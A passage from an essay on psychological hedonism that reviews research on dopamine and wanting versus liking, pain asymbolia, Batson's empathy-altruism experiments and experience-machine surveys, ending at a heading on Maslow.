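For a long time, many scientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly do whatever switched on an electrode in a particular part of their brains. According to *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013), the rats preferred this to eating, drinking, mating or caring for their young, and would starve unless someone took them away. Olds and Milner concluded that they had found a pleasure centre, and later researchers linked it to pathways that use dopamine.

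Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain still seem to enjoy sugar, which suggests that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and added a study of such rats. The rats will starve beside a full bowl unless someone feeds them, but they still make the usual pleased faces when sugar reaches their tongues, and they can learn to find a taste disgusting.

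Raising dopamine increases wanting but, again, doesn't change liking. In a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*, Smith and colleagues, including Berridge, describe mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine to more than one and a half times the normal level. The mice worked harder, faster and longer for sweet food and were harder to distract, but they didn't make pleased faces more often when they tasted it. Amphetamine, which also raises dopamine, had the same effect in rats. Other treatments do change liking. In another chapter, Aldridge and Berridge describe a small area of the ventral pallidum, deep in the front half of the brain, where chemical stimulation can double a rat's pleased reactions to a taste.

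This suggests another explanation for what Olds and Milner's rats did. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review, Berridge points out that when experimenters switched on such electrodes themselves, rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after pups. That makes sense if the current made them want things, but would be strange if it simply made them feel satisfied. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges to have sex or drink when the current was on, and they kept pressing the button that delivered it.

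The human evidence is less clear. In the best-known case, a patient of the American psychiatrist Robert Heath pressed a button to stimulate his own brain well over a thousand times in one session, and protested when Heath's team took it away. The team reported that he was euphoric, but Berridge doubts that the records describe pleasure at all. Nobody can now ask the man whether it felt good or whether he only felt that he had to press again.

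### The salt experiment

An animal could want something it had never liked, if wanting depends on the body's present state as well as past experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with rats that had never lacked salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the apparatus squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least fifty salt trials, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

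One night, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain respond as if the body were short of salt. The next day they brought out the salt lever but gave no salt solution after it. The first time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. Their interest in the other levers didn't change. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

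In the standard formula for learned value, each value is a running record of past rewards. The rats' record for this lever was entirely bad, and they had not tasted the strong solution since the injections, so nothing in the record could have made the lever attractive. A model like Keramati and Gutkin's, in which reward depends on need, doesn't explain the attraction by itself, because its learner would still have to taste the salt in the new state before revaluing the lever. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is each time the animal meets it, based on what the cue predicts and what the body currently needs.

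The rats' wanting and liking changed together in this experiment. It therefore isn't quite a case of wanting without liking, though people sometimes cite it as one, as Garson does in passing. Over 80% of the rats made pleased faces at the lever towards the end of the time it was out. When they tasted the salt solution later that day, they made about forty times as many pleased reactions to it as on any earlier day. The experiment shows that a rat can want something it has never enjoyed, but a hedonist can still say that the rat was attracted by a pleasure it expected or had begun to feel.

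Dopamine's role in this is also uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the need for salt together strongly activated dopamine areas in a separate set of rats. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of these areas, the nucleus accumbens, did not change the animals' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. Dopamine might still matter for the cue, since consuming salt is different from rushing at a cue for it.

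### Two systems in one rat

Balleine's rats acted as if they didn't know that food is better when one is hungry, but the rats in the salt experiment acted as if they knew that salt is better when one lacks it, even though they'd had no chance to learn this. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI, discusses this puzzle in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* and points to a detail that Balleine noticed in 1992. The rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened it.

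So in one session, a single rat can take account of its hunger in one action and ignore it in another. This is good evidence that the two laboratories were studying different processes and that their results don't conflict.

Researchers still disagree about what separates the processes. Dickinson and Balleine think that Berridge's "wanting" drives reflexes and habits, while felt pleasure sets the goals of deliberate action. Byrnes thinks the difference is mainly timing. In his model, inborn circuits low in the brain respond to a prediction that salt or food is about to arrive, and this prediction fades within seconds or after a few intervening steps. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, and the flap was right in front of the food, but the food lever was several steps away from it. An experimenter could compare the two accounts by leaving half a minute between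 the salt lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, the rats should then lose their sudden interest in the lever, even though it is still only a cue.

Drug experiments also favour two processes. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a food cue from making rats work harder, but didn't stop rats from learning, by tasting sugar while hungry, that sugar was now worth more (*Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*).

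However, an earlier experiment by the same researchers is a problem for the hedonic interface theory. In 2009 they blocked opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, in different parts of rats' brains. Hungrier rats normally lick sugar water in a way that suggests they find it tastier, and they also work harder for it. Blocking opioids in the ventral pallidum or in part of the nucleus accumbens removed the change in licking but left the rats working just as hard. Blocking them in the basolateral amygdala removed the extra work but not the change in licking. If licking is a good measure of pleasure, the first group of rats valued sugar more without enjoying it more, and the theory is wrong about where that value came from. Its defenders could reply that the licking is only a reflex and that the pleasure the rat feels arises elsewhere. But the theory's best support comes from drugs that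 change these same reactions, so its defenders would have to explain why the reactions are good evidence in one case and not in the other.

### Pain without suffering, and life without pain

Unlike rats, people can describe their feelings, and brain damage sometimes separates feelings that normally occur together. Patients with pain asymbolia say they feel pain, but they don't mind it. In 1988 the neurologists Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six such patients, all with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex behind the temple. The patients could recognise a painful stimulus but didn't pull away from it properly or show the usual distress.

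The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that such patients keep the sensation of pain but lose its unpleasantness. The pain doesn't feel bad, so they don't pull away, as a hedonist would expect. Another philosopher, Colin Klein, pointed out that these patients also fail to react to threats that cause no pain, such as a raised fist. He argued that they have stopped caring about their bodies. If so, pain doesn't bother them because they no longer care about the damage it signals, and caring explains the unpleasantness instead of the other way round. Six people with somewhat different injuries are too few to decide between these readings, but Grahek's explains the lack of reaction to threats less well.

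A few people are born unable to feel pain. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues studied six of them, from three families in northern Pakistan, and found mutations in a gene that pain nerves need in order to fire. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the end of the tongue. The first case the researchers heard of was a boy in the region who put knives through his arms and walked on hot coals as street theatre. He died just before his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

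These children show how much people normally rely on pain to protect them. But the mutation stops the nerve signal before it reaches the brain, which removes both the feeling of pain and every unconscious process the signal would have started, so the cases don't show that the feeling itself protects people. They are more useful against the stronger claim that all other motives grow out of avoiding bodily pain. If that were true, people who had never felt any should have hardly any motives, yet they get hungry, love their families and want to impress their friends. A hedonist can still trace those motives to grief, loneliness and other kinds of suffering, but not to bodily pain.

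### Too much wanting and too little

People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine cells, and doctors treat them with L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. A minority take far more of it than they need. In 2006, Andrew Evans and colleagues gave L-DOPA to eight such patients and scanned their brains, along with those of eight patients who took the drug as prescribed. The compulsive users released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, the part of the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. The more they released, the more they said they wanted the drug, but their ratings of how much they liked it did not rise with dopamine release.

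This fits Berridge's distinction well, and the evidence comes from people who could say what they felt. But a study of eight patients could easily miss a real link with liking. A hedonist can also say that the patients wanted relief, since they can become stiff, anxious and miserable when a dose wears off.

Depression may weaken desire without dulling every pleasure, although doctors ask depressed patients about "interest or pleasure" as if these were one thing. In several small studies, depressed people rated the taste of sugar water about as pleasant as healthy people did. Michael Treadway and colleagues (2012) let about twenty depressed patients choose between an easy task for a dollar and a much harder one, a hundred rapid key presses with the little finger, for up to about four dollars. The patients chose the hard task less often than healthy people did.

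So some depressed people may still enjoy things but have trouble working for them. They may also have been tired, or have doubted that their effort would pay off. Sugar is also a poor test of the pleasures depressed people say they miss, since a man might still like sweet tea but get nothing from seeing his grandchildren.

Damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into movement, can cause a striking loss of drive. In 1989 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described eight patients with such damage. Left alone, such patients may sit for hours doing nothing, without feeling bored, and they say their minds are empty. If someone tells them to do something, they do it fairly normally.

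Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested thirteen of these patients in 2008. The patients squeezed a handle harder when an experimenter told them to, but when a harder squeeze would win them more money, they squeezed about as hard for a small sum as for a large one. Yet their palms sweated more for the larger sums. Thirteen people with Parkinson's disease, tested for comparison, also sweated more for larger sums, but they squeezed harder for them too. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the patients could still respond emotionally to the reward, but that this response no longer affected what they did.

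This looks like liking without wanting, the opposite of the Parkinson's cases. But sweating measures arousal, and a person can sweat over a prize without feeling pleasure at the prospect. Many of these patients also seem emotionally flat. In 2006 doctors described a heavy drug user with damage to a neighbouring part of the basal ganglia on both sides. He lost his cravings, but he also stopped enjoying alcohol and reported little pleasure in anything.

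### What the evidence does to hedonism

Berridge's mice don't refute inferential hedonism, which is a claim about desires that depend on beliefs. "Wanting" in his sense is a pull that need not depend on beliefs. The mice also liked the sugar as much as ever, so if they had any expectations, they may well have expected to enjoy it.

Garson knew of nobody who strongly wants something without expecting pleasure from it, and asked Berridge about this. He accepts that wanting and liking depend on different brain mechanisms, so such a person is possible in theory, but he denies that this shows such a person has ever existed.

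Garson is right about the record. Few researchers have asked patients what they expect to feel, and Evans asked how much his patients liked the drug, which is a different question. But this gap helps hedonists less than it might seem to. A natural hedonist view is that people want things more when they expect more pleasure from them. If a patient's desire for L-DOPA keeps growing while he expects no more pleasure from each dose than before, something other than expected pleasure is making the desire grow, even if he still expects some pleasure.

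A hedonist might answer that wanting is itself a kind of pleasure. Sizer thinks "pleasure" covers both the excitement of pursuing something and the contentment of having it, and that these correspond roughly to Berridge's two systems. On her account, a gambler who no longer enjoys winning may still get the first sort of pleasure. But this would not rescue inferential hedonism, because the gambler's excitement comes from wanting to win and so can't be the reason he wants to. Butler made much the same argument about food and stones.

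Schroeder (2014), in *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, argues that Berridge's findings don't refute hedonism on their own but can do so with the help of some philosophical principles. One such principle could come from Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which holds that to want something for its own sake is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, in the sense that getting it drives a certain kind of learning. If the brain treats water or a friend's safety as a reward in this sense, whether or not pleasure follows, then the person wants it for its own sake, and hedonism is false.

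The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the principle. Someone who thinks that a desire is a disposition to act, or to feel pleased, can accept every finding about dopamine and still reject the conclusion. Schroeder is surely right, though, that some such principle is necessary. A scan can show that a signal in the brain rises and falls, but we need a theory of desire to determine whether that signal is a desire, a cause of one, or neither.

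### One scale for every need

Even if pleasure isn't the source of all desires, people might use it to compare them, as the physiologist Michel Cabanac argued. In 1971 he described how the same stimulus can feel good or bad depending on what the body needs. Cool water on the hand is pleasant when someone is overheated but unpleasant when they are chilled, and a sweet drink loses its appeal after several glasses of sugar water. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reports a similar effect with ordinary meals. People who have eaten their fill of one food rate its pleasantness at zero and stop wanting it, but they usually still want other foods.

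Cabanac then reasoned that an animal which is both cold and hungry can't always deal with both at once, so it needs a way to compare how cold it is with how hungry it is. He proposed that pleasure is the "common currency" for this comparison, and that the animal does whatever brings the most pleasure, or the least displeasure, overall.

Cabanac tested this on people in swimsuits walking on a treadmill in a cold room. Sometimes he set the slope and let them choose the temperature, and sometimes he set the temperature and let them choose the slope. In separate sessions they rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the effort were. The sum of the two ratings predicted fairly well which combinations they chose. In another experiment, he paid people by the minute to hold a painful half-sitting position against a wall, and they held it longer when he paid them more. Rats make similar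 trades. They will leave a warm nest that has ordinary food in it and run through freezing air for something tastier, but they keep their meals out there short.

These experiments show that people and rats can weigh very different things against each other, but they are weaker evidence that they do so by comparing pleasure. Someone may rate a steep slope as unpleasant because she notices she would rather avoid it, in which case her rating reflects a comparison her brain has already made. Dickinson and Balleine accept that felt pleasure helps set the values of goals, but they think people usually compare the stored values and need not feel anything when they choose. Keramati and Gutkin's model combines hunger and thirst into a single number for drive and does not include feeling.

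In 1994 Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal let rats choose between sugar water and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats traded one against the other and preferred the two together to either alone, so they must value both on a common scale. If Berridge is right that such stimulation brings little pleasure, that scale must measure how much the rat wants each thing rather than how much pleasure it gives, and pleasure would be only one influence on wanting.

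### The feeling or its cause

A drug that reduces nausea acts on nerve cells first and affects feelings, if at all, only as a result. So when a rat given the drug goes on wanting sugar water, the reason could be either the missing feeling or the missing nerve activity, and the rat would press the lever just as often in both cases. Dickinson and Balleine accept this. They compare their interface to a factory device that converts the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer. An unconscious device of that kind could have evolved to signal the body's needs to the planning system. They believe that feeling evolved to do this instead, but none of their experiments with rats tests this.

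Some reactions that look like pleasure need very little of the brain. Rats make pleased faces at sugar even after surgeons have disconnected everything above the brainstem, and so do babies born without most of their brains. Few people would conclude from this that these babies enjoy sugar as others do. The faces are therefore only an indirect sign of feeling, and Berridge's quotation marks are sensible.

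Experiments on healthy people suggest that unconscious processes can affect motivation as well. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) showed people a picture of a pound coin or a penny, sometimes too briefly for them to tell which, and let them win part of that sum by squeezing a handle. People squeezed harder for the pound even when they couldn't say which coin they had seen. Piotr Winkielman and colleagues (2005) flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to notice. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, although they reported no change in mood.

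A defender of feeling could reply that introspection is a poor guide to pleasure, so Winkielman's drinkers may have felt it briefly and failed to report it. A second reply is that both experiments changed how hard people pursued something they already valued, whereas Dickinson and Balleine claim that feeling is necessary for giving a new goal its value. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to give people an unfamiliar drink together with something that their brains treat as good but that they don't feel, and see whether they later went out of their way to get the drink.

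## Experiments on whether people want only their own good feelings

An inferential hedonist thinks a woman who helps a stranger ultimately wants her own pleasure or relief. We can't test this just by watching her help, because helping usually relieves both the stranger and her. An experimenter has to offer her the good feeling without the helping and see whether she still helps. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have done this since the early 1980s by giving people easier ways to feel better. Nozick imagined a more extreme offer, a machine that would give a person any experience she liked. Researchers have since asked people whether they would accept it.

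### Elaine and the electric shocks

In *Brief Lives*, John Aubrey describes how the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar. When he had to explain why, Hobbes said the money relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his answer as an early version of a popular explanation of kindness, that people help in order to stop feeling bad.

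Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued instead that a person who feels sympathy or tenderness for someone in need acquires an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. Batson calls this feeling empathy and distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety. Hedonists can agree that empathy makes people more likely to help, but they disagree with Batson about why.

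Batson tested this by varying how easily people could leave. If someone only wants to stop feeling upset, leaving should work as well as helping, and it is easier. But if she wants the other person to stop suffering, leaving won't achieve that.

In an experiment published in 1981 by Batson and colleagues, 44 female students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, who was really an actor in a recording. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random while she worked on a task, and after two trials she explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student if she would take Elaine's place. If they refused, half the students could go home, and the other half would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters had earlier shown each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's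 values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

This is how many agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine like the student | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The students who had little in common with Elaine behaved as Hobbes's explanation predicts, since most helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. The students who resembled her helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had eleven people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of being able to leave on the students who resembled Elaine. But Batson's team found the same pattern in several further experiments, which used other kinds of need and another way of varying empathy.

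Batson's team also found a limit in a 1983 study. When they told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. The team had expected this, because a desire can be ultimate without being strong. A woman may want Elaine's suffering to end for Elaine's sake but want even more to avoid being hurt herself.

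### Leaving without forgetting

In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010) thought Batson had shown that experiments could advance this debate, but they doubted that he had ruled out the wish for relief. Batson had assumed that students expected to feel better once Elaine was out of sight. This is plausible for someone who hardly cares about her, but someone who leaves her own mother in great distress doesn't expect to feel fine soon afterwards. If the students who felt empathy expected to stay troubled by the thought of Elaine, they could get relief only by helping, and a hedonist would also predict that they would help when leaving was easy.

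Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who felt empathy still tended to help when they expected this to be fairly easy. That is good evidence against the haunting explanation in experiments like Batson's, where the person in need is a stranger. It is weaker evidence about families, because it is hard to persuade people that they will soon forget about a parent in need.

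### Relief from sadness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested that people help to relieve their own sadness. Seeing someone suffer makes them sad, and they have learned since childhood that doing good cheers them up. Leaving the room would end their alarm but not necessarily their sadness. If he is right, people should help less when something else cheers them up.

In 1987 Cialdini and colleagues reported two experiments that supported the idea that people who feel empathy help others to relieve their own sadness. In one, people who felt empathy became less helpful after they unexpectedly received money or praise. In the other, everyone took a harmless drink or pill described as a drug, and the experimenters told some of them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing. These people had no reason to expect that helping would make them less sad, and they helped less.

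Other researchers did not get the same results. In a 1988 study by another team, a mood-fixing drug did not reliably reduce helping among people who felt empathy. In 1989 Batson and colleagues told some people that an upcoming experience would lift their mood anyway. If people help only to cheer themselves up, this should have removed their reason to help, but those who felt empathy still helped about as much. Surprise money or praise may also distract people from someone else's troubles, which would explain Cialdini's first result even if people were not helping to improve their own mood.

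In 1990, John Dovidio and colleagues tested Cialdini's account in another way. People heard about a young woman with two different problems and imagined how she felt about one of them. They became more willing to help, but only with that problem. If they had wanted a good deed to cheer them up, helping with either problem should have worked. Hedonists could reply that a person made sad by one particular problem needs to see that problem solved, but they would then have to give up Cialdini's claim that helping works like any other pleasant experience. The evidence as a whole counts against his account, though one side of this dispute ran many of the experiments and the samples were small.

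### Blame, guilt and shared joy

People might also help because they fear what others will think of them. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and others had students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student far from home, and then asked if they would spend time with her. For some students, the notes and replies were in sealed envelopes, the questionnaires were anonymous, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Other students knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused. In both groups, students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than students who had tried to stay objective.

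People can feel guilty about not helping even when no one else knows, so in 1988 Batson's team gave people an excuse not to help, such as telling them that most others had declined. People who felt little empathy took the excuse, but those who felt more still helped.

The same studies also tested whether people help for the satisfaction of having done a good deed. If they do, they should be disappointed when a sufferer is rescued before they can act. But people who felt empathy for a woman facing electric shocks were about as pleased when she escaped the shocks by luck as when they had helped her.

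A hedonist can still say that people help for the pleasure of seeing the other person happy. Adam Smith mentioned this pleasure when he wrote that a man needs others to be happy "though he derives nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it". *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) tested the hedonist's explanation in three experiments. In one, some people knew that they would hear how the woman they helped was getting on, and others knew that they would not. Those who felt empathy did not need the promise of news in order to help. In the other two, people learned how likely a needy person was to improve and then chose whether to hear an update about her. People looking for joy should have been keenest on an update when good news was likely, but those who felt empathy did not show this pattern.

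### Egoistic explanations that remain

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, and no combination of them, could account for all this evidence. He compared his reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. But this reasoning works only if the list of possible explanations is complete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a selfish explanation that Batson never investigated. If his students believed that God could see their decisions despite the sealed envelopes and would punish them for neglecting someone they pitied, they might have helped Janet out of fear. Experimenters could begin to test this by comparing people who believe in a punishing God with people who don't.

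Cialdini later proposed that people help when they feel at one with the person in need. In a 1997 paper, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to represent their relationship with that person by choosing among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. These ratings predicted helping, and empathy seemed to add nothing to the prediction. If a helper no longer distinguishes herself from the other person, her help may be self-interested. But she would have to believe that they were literally one person, and the circles don't measure that. A woman can choose overlapping circles for herself and her sister and still know which of them has toothache. Batson's team also repeated the work with what they considered better methods and found that empathy did matter.

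People may also help because they want to do their duty or follow the rules of their culture. Batson admitted that he had no clear evidence for or against ultimate desires of this kind. If they exist, some of the people who helped in his experiments may not be altruists, but inferential hedonism is still false, because a desire to do one's duty is not a desire for pleasure. Someone who helps automatically out of habit, without wanting anything from it, is not a counterexample to inferential hedonism, because the theory is about what people ultimately want.

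Most of these experiments are old and used small samples. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a preregistered online study of 680 people and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. Hedonists also accept that link, so repeating the comparisons of easy and difficult escape on a similar scale would be more useful. In 2020 McAuliffe and others combined the results of many experiments that used Batson's instructions. Telling people to stay objective reduced their empathy, but telling them to imagine the sufferer's feelings did not significantly increase it. The "high empathy" groups may therefore have been reacting as they ordinarily would to a person in trouble.

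Together, these studies make it likely that some people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake. A defender of hedonism can still explain different results by different selfish motives, such as guilt for one and fear of God for another. But she then has to explain why some other selfish motive was always present whenever Batson's team removed the one they were testing.

### Nozick's machine

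Batson could remove only one reward at a time, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that offered all of them at once. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers a version from 1989, in which the person enters for life and forgets having done so. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

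Nozick thought people would refuse, and that their refusal would show that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue about what makes a life good, but it also bears on motives. If inferential hedonism is true, anyone who believes the machine will do what Nozick says should want to get in.

Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers gave students the 1974 version, 84% refused. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter description, and 71% refused.

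About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to ignore part of Nozick's story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. A hedonist who expects a breakdown has a good reason to stay out. The other refusals still make up about 55% of the whole sample. Another 9% of those who refused said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, and a hedonist could also give that reason.

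Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is a different choice, because someone who takes the pill stays in the real world and only feels better about it. Still, nearly half the people turned down extra pleasure even when they would have kept their real friends and jobs. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances, though some may have distrusted pills.

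### Already in the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned whether people refuse to enter an experience machine because they value reality. He reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine. They could stay or go back to reality. If people want above all to live in the real world, most should choose to leave.

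De Brigard gave each version to 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only about 13% chose to leave the machine. (The Internet Encyclopedia gives this figure for the reversed machine in general, but it comes from the prison version.) When he didn't describe real life, the students were almost evenly divided. Those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco were also evenly divided.

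De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer things to stay as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives some ordinary examples. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap at no cost, but only about 10% did. In another, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they were told they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

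Nozick asks whether people would leave their familiar real life for the machine, while De Brigard asks whether they would leave a familiar life in the machine for reality. Attachment to the familiar would favour staying put in both cases, but groups of 24 are too small to measure this attachment precisely. Rowland pointed out in 2017 that reversing the question doesn't remove the bias and only makes it favour the machine.

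### Choosing for Boris

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to weaken the bias toward keeping life as it is. He asked students to choose between an experience machine and real life for a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself more there. Either choice would change part of Boris's life, and people are presumably less attached to a stranger's life than to their own.

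Weijers made these changes in steps. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and saying he had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12, bringing the share to 55%. These last two changes added 24 points in all, so attachment to the familiar seems to explain a good part of the usual refusal. The distracting details explain some of the rest, but 45% still chose reality.

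Rowland later asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives that a stranger could choose, one real and one not. More than 90% said the stranger should choose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, so anyone who was indifferent had to pick one, and may have picked the more respectable answer.

### Missing the people, not the place

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that it isn't irrational to keep what one has if it includes one's family. De Brigard's artist in Monaco would lose all his friends. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the importance of relationships with two surveys of Americans recruited online. In the first, 42% of 140 people said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. The second survey added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never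 be in contact again. Of the 101 people who took it, 68% said it would be best to accept.

This suggests that much of reality's appeal is that other people are in it. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) leaves open whether the wish to keep one's relationships is a bias, and notes that simulated copies of loved ones might satisfy it. A hedonist would also predict the rise from 42% to 68%, because a real life without family or friends would be lonelier and less pleasant. The first survey is harder for a hedonist to explain, because a majority turned down a life described as vastly more enjoyable.

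Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so this result may be due to chance. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes refusals to status quo bias and a dislike of risk, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

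### A bias is still a motive

These biases matter more to the debate about well-being than to the debate about motives. If people refuse the machine out of irrational attachment to the familiar, their refusal is poor evidence that reality makes a life better. But someone who gives up a lifetime of greater pleasure to keep her present life still seems to want something besides pleasure, even if her choice is irrational. So does anyone who stayed in the machine despite thinking that Monaco would be more enjoyable.

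In surveys by Weijers and Guido Löhr, some people refused to enter the machine because of their responsibilities to others. One philosopher said that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. Researchers interested in well-being treat this as a mistake, because the question is supposed to be about what is best for oneself, but these answers are exactly what matters in a test of motives. Guilt doesn't easily explain them, since the machine would erase any memory of having left the family behind. Weijers's later surveys are less useful here because he told people to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves.

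A hedonist can reply that the thought of the tank is unpleasant now, and that people avoid immediate discomfort even when this does them serious harm, as when they put off going to the dentist. This probably explains some refusals. But if a father is horrified by the thought of never seeing his real children again, his horror seems to come from wanting to see them, so he would not be refusing just to get rid of the horror.

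A bigger weakness is that nobody has offered anyone such a machine. Smith complained that people filling in a questionnaire are not facing a real decision. The Internet Encyclopedia answers that a calm judgement is a better guide to what is valuable. That may be true, but inferential hedonism is about what moves people when they act. Batson's students at least believed that they would get real shocks. The surveys provide some evidence against inferential hedonism, but weaker evidence than his experiments do.

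### What a desire is for and why it lasts

Suppose Batson is right and the students who agreed to take Elaine's place wanted her suffering to end for her own sake. They might have acquired that desire because their parents hugged them whenever they comforted a crying sibling. The desire might also last only because kindness usually feels good. Reinforcement hedonism allows this, since it permits any ultimate desire that pleasure sustains. Garson took the idea partly from the philosopher Hugh LaFollette, who rejected egoism but thought that people gradually do less of whatever doesn't satisfy them, including good deeds.

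Batson's experiments could not have shown whether a student's concern for others was inborn or learned through years of pleasure. Batson varied what each student stood to gain from a single decision, but a desire built up over years will not disappear because one good deed goes unrewarded. The student would take the shocks in either case.

The experience machine has the same limit. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people's wish to stay in touch with reality may come from the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes all their desires. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that most people prefer the less pleasant option, which makes the machine a counterexample to psychological hedonism. That is a fair reply to the view that people secretly choose the most pleasant life, but it doesn't answer Silverstein's claim about how their desires arose. For example, a woman whose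 real friends have always brought her joy may now want real friends even if having them means less joy.

In 2019, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz proposed distinguishing kinds of altruism by where the desire for someone else's good comes from. They call the desire "non-classical" altruism if the person acquired it through reward, and "classical" if it came, for example, from an inborn concern for unrelated members of one's group. They count both as altruism because in both cases the person really wants the other to do well.

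Experiments with small children bear more directly on the origins of the desire to help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about 18 months would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. They did so without a reward and with their parents absent. Rewarding children for helping seemed to make them less willing to help later, which is hard to explain if they help for rewards. But children of that age have already received many smiles and thanks, and a reinforcement hedonist can say that the reward distracted them from the pleasure of helping.

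A desire that outlasts the pleasure it brings would count against reinforcement hedonism. To look for one, researchers might study volunteers who visit patients with severe dementia, since such patients can neither thank the volunteers nor visibly improve. The researchers could regularly ask the volunteers how much pleasure or relief they get from the visits and from thinking about them. If the volunteers' concern faded along with the pleasure, the researchers would still have to find out which had caused the other to fade.

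## Surveys and lists of basic human motives

Batson tested one possible motive at a time, but other psychologists have tried to list all the basic motives. Their lists vary greatly in length. Daniel Starch named 44 needs in 1923, while Edward Deci and Richard Ryan settled on three.

In 2013 Robert Aunger and Valerie Curtis, who study the evolution of behaviour, compared 20 of the best-known lists of basic human motives. Only five motives appeared in most of them: affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture. About a third of the motives appeared in just one list.

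Hunger is not among the five motives, although it clearly motivates people. Some authors were interested only in social life, and others deliberately left out bodily needs, so a motive's absence from a list does not necessarily mean that people lack it.

### Maslow's order

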